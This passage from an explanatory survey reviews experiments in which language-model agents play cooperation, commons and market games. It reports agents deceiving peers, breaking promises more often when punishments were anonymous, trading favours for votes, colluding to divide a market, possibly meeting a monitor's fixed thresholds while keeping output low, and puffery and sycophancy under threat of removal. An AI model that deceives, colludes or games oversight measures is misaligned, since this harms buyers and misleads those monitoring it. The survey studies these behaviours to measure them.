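When a match has a 75% chance of ending after each round, the probability of another round, *w*, is only 1/4, which is too low for the threat of future defection to sustain cooperation. Gemini began defecting almost constantly, while GPT-4o-mini cooperated more than before and was eliminated by the third phase. Only Gemini and a version of tit-for-tat that defects in the first round survived.

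Gemini and GPT-4o-mini had nearly the same average score per move in that tournament, at 2.207 and 2.171. But selection depended on how a type compared with the others in the same phase, and GPT-4o-mini played in only the first two phases. Averages over a whole tournament can therefore obscure why a type died out.

The population did not change at 25%, a level Payne and Alloui-Cros call a "sweet spot" for stability. Rounding may partly explain this. A type with two agents must score about 12% above the average to gain a third agent, or 13% below it to lose one, so smaller differences have no effect. A larger population would show whether any type was slowly gaining.

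Another tournament included Claude 3 Haiku, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o-mini and two simple programs. All three models cooperated in more than 92% of their moves, but they reacted differently to betrayal. After a round in which only the opponent had defected, Claude cooperated 63% of the time, GPT-4o-mini 47% and Gemini 9%. The overall rate hides such differences, so it helps to measure cooperation separately after each possible outcome of the previous round. Each of these tournaments ran only once, with models that have since been replaced, so the final counts are weak evidence of which company's models would win today.

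### Agents that read each other's programs

In an open-source game, each player submits a program that receives the other program's code as input, so it does not have to infer the opponent's strategy from past moves. This can make cooperation stable even in a single round. For example, a program could cooperate only with exact copies of itself. If both players submit it, both cooperate. If one player submits anything else, the program defects against that player.

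*Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) first tests whether models understand such code. The models had to predict whether each of 239 prisoner's dilemma programs would cooperate for ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperates. OpenAI's o4-mini was right 88% of the time, and 84% when meaningless strings replaced all the names in the code.

They then had agents running Kimi K2 write programs for ten matches in a row, showing each agent its opponent's previous program each time. They told some agents to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deception or exploitation, and some to use deception where it helped. They built a payoff table for the three types of agent and applied replicator dynamics to it.

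In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, an all-cooperative population and an all-deceptive one were both stable, so the starting mix determined the outcome. In the Coin Game, players move on a grid and can collect their own coins or take the other player's at that player's expense. There, the plain payoff maximisers took over from every starting mix. A strategy's success in the prisoner's dilemma is therefore weak evidence about how it will do in other social dilemmas, even when the agents run on the same model.

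The programs analysed the opponent's code most in the first match and much less afterwards, when they relied more on the history of play. All agents in the experiment could see each other's code, so the results do not show how much this transparency helped cooperation.

### Separating selection from biased rewriting

In all these experiments, successful types spread without anyone rewriting them. In real deployments, people may instead ask a model to improve on instructions that worked. *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) studied this with a donor game. In each round, one agent could give some of its resources to another, who received twice the amount. No two agents met more than once, so a donor could not expect the recipient to return the favour. However, donors saw what the recipient had last given, and what up to two earlier donors in the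 chain had given.

Each generation had 12 agents and played 12 rounds. The richest six survived, and six new agents wrote strategies after reading the survivors' strategies and scores. The researchers did five runs of ten generations for each model, and all agents in a run used the same model.

Over the generations, average resources grew with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, did not reliably grow with Gemini 1.5 Flash, and fell with GPT-4o. The Claude agents succeeded in only three of five runs. In those three runs, agents gave away 50% to 54% of their resources on average in the first generation, compared with 44% and 47% in the other two. Vallinder and Hughes suspect that cooperation has to start above some threshold, though five runs are too few to locate it.

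Selection may not have caused these trends. New agents were prompted to modify the survivors' advice. If Claude tends to make any strategy it rewrites more generous, donations would rise even if the survivors were a random half of the population. Vallinder and Hughes raise this possibility and note that new agents were often more generous than the survivors in the best Claude run, but often less generous in the best GPT-4o run.

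*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) included a control for this problem. Its 20 agents all ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, differed only in their instructions, and solved arithmetic problems for 25 rounds. One market fined agents for wrong answers, and another charged them for each token (a word or piece of a word) they wrote. Bankrupt agents were removed, and Claude created each replacement by rewriting a successful agent's instructions. The agents never learned the payment rules or their results, so they could not adapt on purpose.

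The neutral control kept the rewriting but removed the selection. In each round, two random agents disappeared, and Claude rewrote the instructions of random survivors to replace them. The researchers ran each condition ten times:

| Condition | Accuracy, first to last round | Tokens per problem, first to last round |
|---|---|---|
| Fines for wrong answers | 37% to 94% | 312 to 443 |
| Charge per token | 37% to 10% | 309 to 160 |
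| No selection | 38% to 67% | 310 to 383 |

Accuracy rose from 37% to 94% with selection, but it also rose to 67% in the control without selection, so selection may not explain the whole increase. With ten runs, the rise in the control was not statistically significant, though it could reflect a real tendency of Claude to make instructions more thorough. Comparing 94% with 67% isolates the effect of selection, and this difference was significant. The increase in tokens in the market with fines was not significantly larger than in the control, so rewriting alone might explain it.

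The evidence is clearer in the market that charged for tokens, where selection and rewriting had opposite effects. Accuracy collapsed, although nobody rewarded wrong answers, because agents that wrote less also made more mistakes. In eight of the ten runs, all the final agents descended from a single original agent.

The control replaced two agents per round, while the market with fines replaced only 0.74 on average. More rewriting gives any bias more chances to accumulate, so comparing that market with the control may understate the effect of selection.

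Pilgrim and colleagues' agents also never played against each other, so the result does not show whether selection caused the rise in Claude's donations in the donor game. An equivalent control for that game would choose the six survivors at random and leave everything else unchanged. If Claude's donations still rose as much, selection would not be the explanation.

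## Measuring cooperation in groups: public goods and shared resources

Researchers study cooperation in groups with two kinds of game. In a public goods game, agents contribute to a pool that benefits everyone. In a shared-resource game, they take from a stock that regrows only if they leave enough of it. Retaliation protects cooperation less well in groups than in pairs, because an agent in a group of five that stops cooperating to punish one member also hurts the three others who did nothing wrong.

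### The public goods game

Suppose five agents get 20 tokens each per round, and each privately decides how many to put into a pool. The game multiplies the pool by 1.6 and divides it equally, so an agent's payoff is

20 − own contribution + 1.6 × (all contributions) / 5

Each token contributed returns 0.32 tokens to each of the five agents, including the contributor. The contributor therefore loses 0.68 tokens for each one it gives, while the group as a whole gains 0.60.

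| Agents giving all 20 tokens | Each contributor earns | Each free-rider earns |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32 | – |
| 4 | 25.6 | 45.6 |
| 3 | 19.2 | 39.2 |
| 0 | – | 20 |

If one player free-rides, the four contributors still earn more than the 20 tokens they would have if nobody gave anything, but if two free-ride, the other three earn less than 20.

### Six models in the Hierarchical Game

These numbers come from *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker*. In it, Seyedin, Yun and colleagues (2026) built the Hierarchical Game by adding messages, a manager and elections to a public goods game. They told every agent to maximise its own earnings over 20 rounds. They ran most conditions five times and published averages without margins of error.

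The table shows how groups made up of a single model behaved without a manager. Each cell gives the cooperation rate, followed by the average contribution out of 20 tokens. Two of the experiments included groups that could not send messages, so there are two sets of results for silent groups.

| Model | Silent, first experiment | Silent, second experiment | Public messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100%, 10.0 | 100%, 10.0 | 100%, 20.0 |
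| GPT-4o | 99.7%, 10.0 | 99.5%, 10.0 | 100%, 12.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96%, 12.0 | 55.5%, 5.6 | 99.5%, 15.0 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 64%, 8.4 | 97%, 9.7 | 100%, 15.1 |
| Grok 3 | 16%, 1.5 | 4.5%, 0.4 | 95%, 19.0 |
| Qwen Plus | 0%, 0.0 | 0%, 0.0 | 55.5%, 5.3 |

The cooperation rate is misleading because it counts any contribution above zero as cooperation. Claude scored 100% both when it gave half its tokens and when it gave all of them, and an agent that gave one token every round would score the same. The average contribution is a better measure. Without a manager, agents earn an average of 20 tokens plus 0.6 for every token in the group's average contribution, so dividing that contribution by 20 gives the group's score on the payoff scale for cooperation. Public messages raised the Claude groups' score from 0.5 to 1.0. Across all six models, they raised the average contribution from 5.9 tokens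 to 14.5.

The two silent columns give a rough idea of the noise. The paper describes the same condition in both experiments, but Gemini's cooperation rate differed by about 40 points between them and DeepSeek's by 33. Seyedin and colleagues also report that private messages can be worse for cooperation than silence. Gemini's rate fell from 55.5% to 31.5% when agents could only write to each other privately. This 24-point drop may be noise, since it is smaller than the gap between Gemini's two silent results.

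When Qwen promised a contribution in a public message, it contributed a substantially different amount 33.5% of the time.

### One defector or two

The researchers then mixed the models, let them send messages, and ran each mix twice without a manager. They classed Grok and Qwen as defectors because the two models gave so little when they could not send messages.

| Group of five | Defectors | Cooperation rate | Average contribution |
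|---|---|---|---|
| Four Claude, one Qwen | Qwen | 99.5% | 19.5 |
| All models except Qwen | Grok | 99.5% | 18.2 |
| All except Grok | Qwen | 85.5% | 17.1 |
| All except GPT-4o | Both | 84% | 16.8 |
| All except DeepSeek | Both | 86.5% | 12.9 |
| All except Claude | Both | 80.5% | 12.9 |
| All except Gemini | Both | 90% | 12.5 |

Seyedin and colleagues conclude that four cooperators can contain one defector, but two defectors are too many without a manager. Four Claude agents kept Qwen near full contribution for all 20 rounds. When Qwen and Grok were in the same group, both agents' contributions drifted towards zero.

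The third row fits this conclusion less well. Qwen was the only defector in that group, but the group did about as well as the one without GPT-4o, which had two defectors. If Qwen had never given anything and the other four models always had, the cooperation rate would have been 80%, not far below the actual 85.5%. Whether a group can restrain a defector may therefore depend on which models are cooperating as well as on the number of defectors. Two runs per group are too few to settle this. *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* uses a more systematic design for groups of four, placing one agent of each type with three agents of each other type in turn.

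The last row is another example of the problem with cooperation rates. Of the four groups with two defectors, the one without Gemini had the highest cooperation rate and the lowest contributions.

### Adding a manager, pay and elections

In the full game, one agent is the manager. It sees what each agent gave, while the others see only the total. Each round, the manager can spend up to 10 tokens from its own earnings on punishments and up to 10 on rewards. Each token it spends takes 3 from the agent being punished or gives 3 to the agent being rewarded.

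With an elected manager, all six groups of five different models reached cooperation rates of 99% to 100%, and their average contributions ranged from 14.9 to 19.9 tokens. Qwen contributed about 19 tokens.

The paper's main result for single-model groups is that Grok's cooperation rate rose from 16% to 100% once a manager could punish it. Most of the improvement may have come from messaging, because the groups with a manager could also send messages and the groups that scored 16% could not. Messages alone brought Grok to 95%. They brought Qwen to 62%, compared with 56% to 76% under a manager.

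In another experiment, one model managed four agents running a different model. The results list no punishments or rewards in any of the six pairings, so the managers must have influenced the agents through messages or the possibility of punishment. Claude agents gave 10.0 tokens on average under a Qwen manager and 19.9 under a Grok manager, although their cooperation rate was 100% in both cases.

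A salary of 5 tokens per round made the manager's job more attractive, and most models made more private offers to trade favours for votes. Per 100 turns, these offers rose from 12 to 26 for Qwen, from 20 to 24 for Claude, and from none to between 1 and 7 for Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok. GPT-4o never made any. Agents kept only 18% of the deals that the researchers could trace. Not every deal was corrupt. In one example, Claude asked for a vote and promised to reward agents that cooperate, which could be good for the group.

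When the researchers hid who had imposed a punishment, the share of misleading promises rose from zero to 2.0% for Claude, 2.4% for GPT-4o and 4.3% for Grok. It hardly changed for Qwen, which was already at 21%. The increases are small, and five runs are too few to be sure of them.

Elections took place every five rounds and rarely replaced the manager. Single-model groups kept their manager in all 27 elections, and mixed groups replaced theirs in 4 of 48, with the role passing between Claude and Grok. Agents disagreed about whether the manager was the best candidate, but votes for other candidates were split among several challengers, so the manager could win without a majority.

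The 27 elections are also less evidence than they seem. A 20-round game has at most four elections, so all 27 could come from as few as seven games. Re-election is also not necessarily a failure if the group is already contributing well. A stronger test would be to install a bad manager and see whether the agents vote it out.

Telling agents that the others were people, AI systems or a mixture made little difference to five of the six models. But agents in these groups could send messages and had an elected manager, and they cooperated at least 96% of the time whatever they were told, so a belief about the others could not have increased cooperation much.

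### Do reasoning models free-ride more?

*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared ordinary models with models trained to reason at length before answering. Seven agents running the same model played 15 rounds of a public goods game, with 20 tokens each and a multiplier of 1.6. In each round, every agent first chose between two groups, one that allowed punishments and rewards and one that did not. The agents could not talk to each other. The study counted any agent that gave 5 tokens or fewer as a free-rider.

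| Model | Average contribution | Free-riders | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 0% | 46.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 0% | 41.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 0% | 45.7 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% | 48.1 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 30% | 37.0 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 0% | 41.5 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 7% | 43.7 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 51% | 43.5 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69% | 39.8 |

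The reasoning models, all from OpenAI, contributed less than the ordinary ones, but more reasoning did not always reduce contributions. With more reasoning effort, o3-mini raised its average contribution from 9.3 to 12.6 tokens, but its payoff fell from 43.7 to 37.0, below the 40 tokens each agent would have earned if nobody had contributed. A study that reported only contributions would have recorded this as an improvement. Punishment probably explains much of the fall in payoff, since each punishment takes 1 token from the punisher and 3 from the target, and the ratio of punishments to rewards rose from 0.22 to 0.88.

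### Do contributions respond to what is at stake?

People in public goods games typically start by contributing about half of their endowment, then give less and less. Bin Tareaf tested eleven small open models in a four-player version. Eight contributed close to what people do in the first round, but none matched people by the end, so a one-round test would have missed the difference for most of the models.

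Giving half may also be a habit that has little to do with the payoffs. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* tests for this by changing the stakes. Six players start with 40 units each, and each contributes 0, 2 or 4 per round for ten rounds. If the pool reaches 120, everyone keeps what they have left. Otherwise, everyone loses it all with probability *p*.

If the players split the target equally, each contributes 20 units and keeps 20. If nobody contributes, each player keeps 40 with probability 1 − *p*, an average of 40(1 − *p*). The group therefore does best by contributing nothing when *p* is below one half, and by just reaching the target when *p* is above it. In an earlier experiment with human players, half of the groups reached the target when *p* was 90%, and none did when it was 10%.

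Four of the five models tested (Qwen3-235B, GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite) gave nearly the same amount, roughly an equal share, at every risk above zero. Grok 4.20 gave much more than its share. A very cautious player might give 20 units even when the risk is low, so these results do not yet prove that the agents were ignoring the stakes.

The clearest evidence comes from situations where contributing is pointless. At zero risk, Claude still contributed 20.9 units on average, Gemini 20.0, Qwen 18.0 and Grok 37.4, while only GPT-5.6 Luna contributed nothing. In another test, the other five players were simple programs that made the outcome certain before the last round. Qwen and Grok still contributed 8 to 16 units per game after that point.

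The wording of the task explains part of this. The original prompt never stated the player's goal. When a neutral version added that "the only thing that matters to you is your own final cash payoff", Claude's contribution at zero risk fell to 0.3 units and Gemini's to 1.4, while Grok still gave 36.7. Claude and Gemini still gave about 20 at both low and high risk. Only GPT-5.6 Luna moved from a low contribution (7.7 units at 10% risk) to an equal share (20.1 at 90%). When asked separately which strategy paid more, Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.6 Luna mostly gave the right answer for each level of risk, but knowing this hardly affected how they played.

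Reporting only the share of games that reach the target would hide most of these differences. All-Gemini and all-Grok groups reached it every time, but Gemini players kept an average of 20 units, while Grok players kept 5. Qwen groups reached it in only 2% of games because nearly all their members stopped contributing in the last round.

In mixed groups, an exact split leaves no margin for one missing contribution, so five Gemini agents and one Qwen agent succeeded in only 11 of 30 games. Groups with five Claude or five Grok agents gave more than necessary and could make up for it. Most agents did respond to each other in one way, giving less as the number of generous Grok agents in the group increased.

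### Shared resources: the GovSim fishery

In a shared-resource game, today's greed reduces what is left for tomorrow. GovSim, which Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperate or Collapse*, introduced, is the standard test for language models. In its fishery, five agents share a lake with 100 tons of fish:

1. Each agent privately decides how much to catch this month.
2. Everyone sees the catches, and the agents discuss them.
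3. The remaining fish double, up to the limit of 100 tons.
4. This repeats for 12 months, unless the stock falls below 5 tons and the fishery collapses.

The agents can take 50 tons a month, or 10 each, forever. If each takes 20, the lake is empty after one month.

Piatti and colleagues tested 15 models in the fishery and in two other settings with the same mathematics, a pasture and a polluted river. Most models ruined the resource almost immediately. The best, GPT-4o, sustained it for the full 12 months in 53% of runs.

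GovSim reports several measures because each one misses something. Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse*, repeated the fishery experiment with three runs per model. The models that had originally passed or failed did so again, and the results show how the measures differ:

| All five agents on | Months survived (maximum 12) | Average catch per agent (maximum 120) | Equality (maximum 100) |
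|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | 12 | 120 | 100 |
| GPT-4o | 12 | 71 | 98.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 1 | 20 | 100 |

GPT-4o preserved the lake by fishing far less than it could have. GPT-4o-mini scored perfectly on equality because each of its five agents took 20 tons, which destroyed the fishery. The equality score is therefore informative only alongside survival and total catch.

GovSim also measures over-use, the percentage of decisions that exceed the sustainable amount. The printed formula compares one agent's catch with the limit for the whole group, which is 50 tons at the start. By that standard, five agents could take 20 tons each, or 100 tons in total, and none of their decisions would count as over-use. The published score of 100% for GPT-4o-mini makes sense only if the limit is each agent's share, so anyone calculating this measure should divide the group limit by five.

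#### Mixing careful and careless agents

Curvo and colleagues also combined DeepSeek-V3, which had sustained the lake, with GPT-4o-mini:

| DeepSeek-V3 agents | GPT-4o-mini agents | Months survived | Average catch per agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 12.0 | 95.9 |
| 3 | 2 | 6.3 | 43.1 |
| 2 | 3 | 1.0 | 24.0 |
| 1 | 4 | 1.3 | 23.6 |

As in the Hierarchical Game, groups could manage one careless agent but usually not two, although one of the three runs with two lasted 12 months. This is not a general rule, because a group of four GPT-4-turbo agents and one GPT-4o-mini agent lasted only 3.7 months.

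GPT-4o-mini usually agreed to fish less once the others had explained the problem. But the agents first talk after the first catch, and by then several careless agents may already have done too much damage. Letting them talk before the first catch would show how much of the collapse is due to the timing of the discussion.

Piatti and colleagues let four GPT-4o agents settle into a routine for three months, then added a newcomer instructed to maximise its own profit. The proportion of runs that lasted 12 months fell from 53% to 33%, and equality fell from 94 to 72.

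#### Understanding the problem or wanting to solve it

Many of these failures seem to come from poor planning rather than greed. GPT-4o-mini's survival time rose from 1 month to 12 when its prompt warned that the stock would shrink if everyone took more than a stated amount. The prompt gave the sustainable amount, so the model did not have to calculate it. Piatti and colleagues present the warning as a form of moral reasoning, in which agents ask what would happen if everybody did the same. However, Silverio, Chezan and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducibility Study*, found that explicit numbers helped agents more than abstract ethical advice, which suggests that the calculation matters more than the moral reasoning.

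This may also explain an apparent contradiction about reasoning models. *[Re] Cooperate or Collapse* (van Erven, Zafeirakis and colleagues, 2025) found that models with reasoning training did better in GovSim than general models of similar size, the opposite of the result in *Corrupted by Reasoning*. Even a selfish agent can gain by leaving fish in the lake for later, so better planning helps. In a public goods game, an agent that plans better can recognize that it gets back less from a contribution than it puts in. The GovSim agents could also talk to each other, so a fair comparison would run the same models in both games, with and without messages.

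Framing also affects the results. Curvo and colleagues replaced the fishery with a mathematically equivalent task in which agents had to remove rubbish from a shared house. GPT-4o-mini, which had emptied the lake in a month, kept the house liveable for all 12 months.

Later work has made the game harder. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), agents write laws that would save the group and then vote them down. *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues, 2026) combined a shared stock with military conflict. Agents that could observe their neighbours attacked more often but preserved more of the stock, so peace and sustainability need separate measures.

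*Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) recommends comparing agents' use of a resource with two benchmarks: a feasible plan that would sustain it, and the path that self-interested users would take. Without the first benchmark, researchers cannot rule out that a resource collapsed because no group could have sustained it in that environment.

### When prosocial agents earn more

Huang, Tharas and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough*, prove that agents that care about the group can each end up richer than selfish ones. The theorem applies to a game that meets three conditions:

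1. Whatever the others do, the group's total payoff is higher if an agent cooperates than if it defects.
2. Every agent earns more when all cooperate than when all defect.
3. Whatever the others do, each agent earns more for itself by defecting.

The third condition means that selfish agents all defect in every equilibrium. The second condition then means that every agent is better off when all cooperate than in any of these equilibria. The first condition means that total payoff is highest when all cooperate.

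The public goods game with five agents meets these conditions if each agent gives either everything or nothing. Giving 20 tokens adds 12 to the group's total but leaves the giver 13.6 worse off, and every agent prefers the 32 tokens it gets when all give to the 20 it keeps when none do. The third condition excludes games in which cooperating is the best reply to cooperation, and also repeated games where the threat of retaliation already makes cooperation worthwhile.

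The theorem compares a group where everyone cooperates with one where everyone is selfish. It does not show that an agent gains by becoming prosocial when no one else does. For example, a lone contributor among four free-riders earns 6.4 tokens, while each of the others earns 26.4. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that a single defector can exploit a prosocial group or make it collapse, and suggest that agents might inspect each other's code before cooperating.

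How much an agent has to care can be calculated. Huang and colleagues describe a prosocial agent as one that maximises its own payoff plus *λ* times the group's total. In the public goods game, giving one token costs the agent 0.68 and adds 0.6 to the total, so it contributes if

0.6λ > 0.68, which means λ > 1.13

Such an agent values the others' payoffs at least 53% as much as its own.

The researchers estimated from one-shot, two-player games that *λ* was about 4.1 for GPT-4o and close to zero for GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 mini, Gemma 4 31B and Grok 4.1 Fast. By that estimate, GPT-4o should have given all 20 tokens in the Hierarchical Game, but it gave about 10. No value of *λ* predicts a steady contribution of half, because an agent that weighs payoffs this way gives everything when *λ* is above the threshold and nothing when it is below. GPT-4o's behaviour looks more like a rule of thumb about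 fair shares than a stable concern for others.

Huang and colleagues also tested their idea in a version of GovSim. Groups whose agents were all told to maximise the total catch survived about four months longer than groups whose agents were told to maximise their own. This shows that agents can act on a shared goal, but not that they would adopt one without being told to.

### Finding out who bears the cost

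A group's average contribution can be high even when one model contributes most of the total. In a public goods game without punishments or rewards, all members receive the same share of the pool, so two agents' payoffs differ by exactly the difference in their contributions. In the collective-risk game, the expected difference is the same if the group reaches the target, and is multiplied by 1 − *p* if it does not. Listing contributions by model is therefore enough to show which models earned less because they contributed more. In the mixed groups of that study, Grok 4.20 earned less than every other model, even though groups that included it usually reached the target.

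An equality score cannot identify the payer. GovSim's score is 100% minus the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality. In the public goods game with five agents, it gives:

| Group | Payoffs | Equality |
|---|---|---|
| One contributor, four free-riders | 6.4 for one, 26.4 for each of four | 86% |
| Four contributors, one free-rider | 25.6 for each of four, 45.6 for one | 89% |

The scores are nearly the same, but in the first group one agent supports four others, and in the second four agents support one. Compared with the 20 tokens each agent would have if nobody contributed, the lone contributor ends up 13.6 tokens worse off, while the four contributors each end up 5.6 tokens better off.

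It is also useful to compare a model's payoff in a mixed group with its payoff among its own copies. In the fishery, agents caught 119 tons each when all five ran on DeepSeek-V3, and 96 on average when GPT-4o-mini replaced one of them. Equality stayed at 98%, so the careless GPT-4o-mini agent and the careful DeepSeek agents had similar catches, and both caught less than agents in the all-DeepSeek group.

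These comparisons assume that all agents have the same rights. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) instead lets one agent take everything left in the pool. An agent's low payoff may then be due to its position rather than its model, so each model needs to play both roles.

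## Measuring competition, exploitation and collusion

When colluding sellers start undercutting each other, their cooperation breaks down but their buyers gain. A low cooperation rate can therefore be good for people outside the game, so competition needs its own measures.

### Four effects of rivalry

Rivalry can have four effects that researchers should measure separately. The last column of the table covers each effect in the repeated prisoner's dilemma described earlier, when GPT-4o's aggressive strategies played against its cooperative ones.

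| Quantity | How to calculate it | Aggressive against cooperative strategies |
|---|---|---|
| Relative performance | The agent's payoff minus its opponent's | 2.09 − 1.55 = 0.54 |
| Exploitation | What the opponent loses, and the agent gains, compared with each playing its own kind | Opponent loses 1.45, agent gains 0.28 |
| Waste | The best possible total payoff minus the actual total, counting everyone affected | 6.00 − 3.64 = 2.36 |
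| Harm to third parties | What outsiders lose because of the players' behaviour | None, because the game has no outsiders |

The aggressive strategies beat their opponents but gained little from it, because most of what the cooperative strategies lost was not gained by any strategy. A ranking by relative performance would not show this.

A measure of waste has to count gains and losses for everyone affected, because a loss to the players can be a gain to others. Two sellers in a price war earn less than they could, but much of the difference goes to their buyers.

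### A market with two firms

A simple market shows how to measure harm to third parties. Suppose two firms make the same product at a cost of $40 per unit. Each decides how many units to sell without knowing the other's choice, and the price then depends on their total output, *Q*:

price = 100 − Q / 2

Economists call this a Cournot market, after Antoine Augustin Cournot, who described it in 1838. It has three useful reference points:

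| Outcome | Units per firm | Price | Profit per firm | Buyers' surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive | 60 | $40 | $0 | $3,600 |
| Equilibrium | 40 | $60 | $800 | $1,600 |
| Collusive | 30 | $70 | $900 | $900 |

Buyers' surplus is the difference between the most buyers would have paid and what they paid, which here equals ½ × *Q* × (100 − price). In the competitive outcome, the firms increase output until the price equals their cost, while in the collusive outcome they choose the total output that maximizes their combined profit.

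The equilibrium lies in between, with each firm selling 40 units. If one firm sells 40 units, the other earns (40 − *q*/2) × *q* from selling *q* units, which is highest when *q* is also 40. Neither firm can therefore gain by changing only its own output. Selfish firms can reach this outcome without coordinating, so it is the usual baseline for collusion. Moving from the equilibrium to the collusive outcome earns the firms $200 more in total and costs the buyers $700.

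For the firms, this is a prisoner's dilemma. If one sells 30 units and the other sells 40, the price is $65, and the first earns $750 while the second earns $1,000. Each firm is better off selling 40 whatever the other does, though both earn more if both sell 30. Competition law tries to prevent firms from cooperating in this way.

A collusion index places an observed price between the equilibrium and the collusive outcome:

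(observed price − equilibrium price) / (collusive price − equilibrium price)

If the firms sell 70 units in total, the price is $65 and the index is (65 − 60) / (70 − 60) = 0.5. A negative value means the market is more competitive than it would be in equilibrium.

Researchers can calculate the same index from profits, but the result may differ. At 70 units the firms earn $1,750 together, so the profit index is (1,750 − 1,600) / (1,800 − 1,600) = 0.75. At 50 units they have cut output below the level that maximizes their joint profit, so they again earn $1,750 and the profit index is still 0.75. But the price is now $75, the price index is 1.5, and the buyers' surplus is $625 instead of $1,225. The price index is therefore the better guide to harm to buyers.

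### Written principles and enforced rules

In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) tested whether rules can stop language models from colluding in such a market. Two firms sold two products, and the sample prompt gives one firm a cost of $40 for product A and $50 for product B. In the 2024 experiment they set out to repeat, the other firm had these costs reversed. Each agent aimed to maximise its firm's long-run profit. It saw past prices, quantities and profits and could keep notes for itself, but could not message the other firm.

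With two products, firms can collude by dividing the market, so that each dominates one product. The researchers looked for two signs of this:

- **Concentration** is the sum of the firms' squared market shares for a product. It is 0.5 if two firms sell equal amounts and 1 if one firm sells everything.
- **Specialisation** is the standard deviation of a firm's output across the two products, divided by its average output. It is 0 if the firm sells equal amounts of both and 1 if it sells only one.

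They compared both measures with their equilibrium values and gave each run a tier from 0 (no evidence of collusion) to 4 (severe). A run reached tier 4 if, for example, specialisation was more than 150% above its equilibrium value.

The experiment had three conditions. In the first, ungoverned condition, firms had no rules. In the second, the prompt contained a set of principles prohibiting collusion, dividing the market and restricting output, along with a warning that somebody might be monitoring. In the third, a program monitored the market and enforced public rules. It started with a warning, then took 35%, 75% or 100% of a firm's profits for the round, and as a last resort suspended the firm. Every round, each firm received a notice stating its own status, its rival's status and how to regain good standing.

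The researchers tested GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, each against a copy of itself and against each of the others. Each of the six pairings played 15 runs per condition, or 90 in total.

| | Ungoverned | Written principles | Enforced rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average tier | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs in tier 3 or 4 | 71% | 69% | 24% |
| Runs in tier 4 | 50% | 44% | 6% |

Enforcement lowered the average tier by 1.28 compared with no rules. This is a large effect, also equal to 1.28 standard deviations. The average fell in all six pairings. Written principles had no reliable effect. They lowered Grok's average tier from 3.20 to 2.40 when it played against itself, but raised GPT-5 Mini's from 2.93 to 3.60.

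Mixing models did not prevent market division. Without rules, the three mixed pairings averaged 3.2 and the three same-model pairings 3.0.

The researchers explain the effect of enforcement with a condition for deterrence. If *p* is the chance that the program detects and punishes collusion, *S* the expected penalty and *G* the gain from colluding, then collusion does not pay when

p × S ≥ G

In the single-product example, each firm gains $100 per round by colluding. If the chance of detection is 25%, the penalty has to be at least $400.

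However, the firms did not all obey from the start. The program issued 303 warnings and 427 fines, and punished or warned at least one firm in 81 of the 90 runs. The notices also told firms to "diversify across commodities" and repeated this with feedback each round, while the written principles did not use those words or give repeated feedback. A fourth condition, with the notices but no fines, would show how much of the improvement came from the penalties.

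### When market shares mislead

The tiers measure how firms divide a market, which is not the same as how much buyers pay. Suppose the firms have the opposite costs described above, and each product's price is again 100 minus half its total output. These are three possible outcomes, with the tiers calculated from the study's definitions:

| Each firm's output of its cheaper and dearer product | Price of each product | Tier |
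|---|---|---|
| 46.7 and 26.7 (equilibrium) | $63.30 | 0 |
| 80 and 5 | $57.50 | 4 |
| 30 and 30 | $70.00 | 0 |

The second row counts as severe collusion, though buyers pay less than in equilibrium. This case is realistic because Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues report that agents in the 2024 experiment often settled on about 80 and 5. In the third row, the firms charge the full collusive price but are placed in the lowest tier because they share both products equally.

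The profits raise a similar doubt. Ungoverned firms earned $79,829 per run on average, about 27.6 times what the two firms would earn in one round in equilibrium ($2,889). The study reprints a notice from round 25, so runs lasted at least 25 rounds. The firms therefore earned at most 11% more per round than in equilibrium, while dividing the market perfectly would have earned them 25% more than in equilibrium. If the runs lasted 28 rounds or more, the firms earned less than in equilibrium.

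Enforcement greatly reduced market division, but the results don't show that buyers were better off, because they include neither prices nor buyers' surplus. Profits fell to $66,815 under enforcement, partly because of fines, so the drop is only weak evidence that prices fell.

The researchers also scored the outcome with the same measures used for enforcement. The program monitored concentration and specialisation, and the firms knew this. A firm could satisfy the program by selling more equal amounts of both products while keeping its total output low, as in the third row. The researchers acknowledge that firms might game fixed thresholds. Scoring the runs by a measure not used in enforcement, such as the price index, would test for this.

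### Debates with only one winner

Rivalry can also waste effort that agents could have spent on their task. *The Hunger Game Debate* (Ma, Ma and colleagues, 2025) studied this in groups of four models: Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4. In each round, every agent read the previous proposals and wrote a new one. In the competitive version, the prompt added that the discussion was a zero-sum game with one winner, and that losers would be "removed from the platform".

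A language model rated every answer from 0 to 4 for four behaviours:

- **Puffery:** exaggerating the value of one's own proposal.
- **Incendiary tone:** trying to provoke fear, anger or urgency.
- **Aggressiveness:** belittling opponents or their ideas instead of refuting them.
- **Sycophancy:** flattering the judge or other agents.

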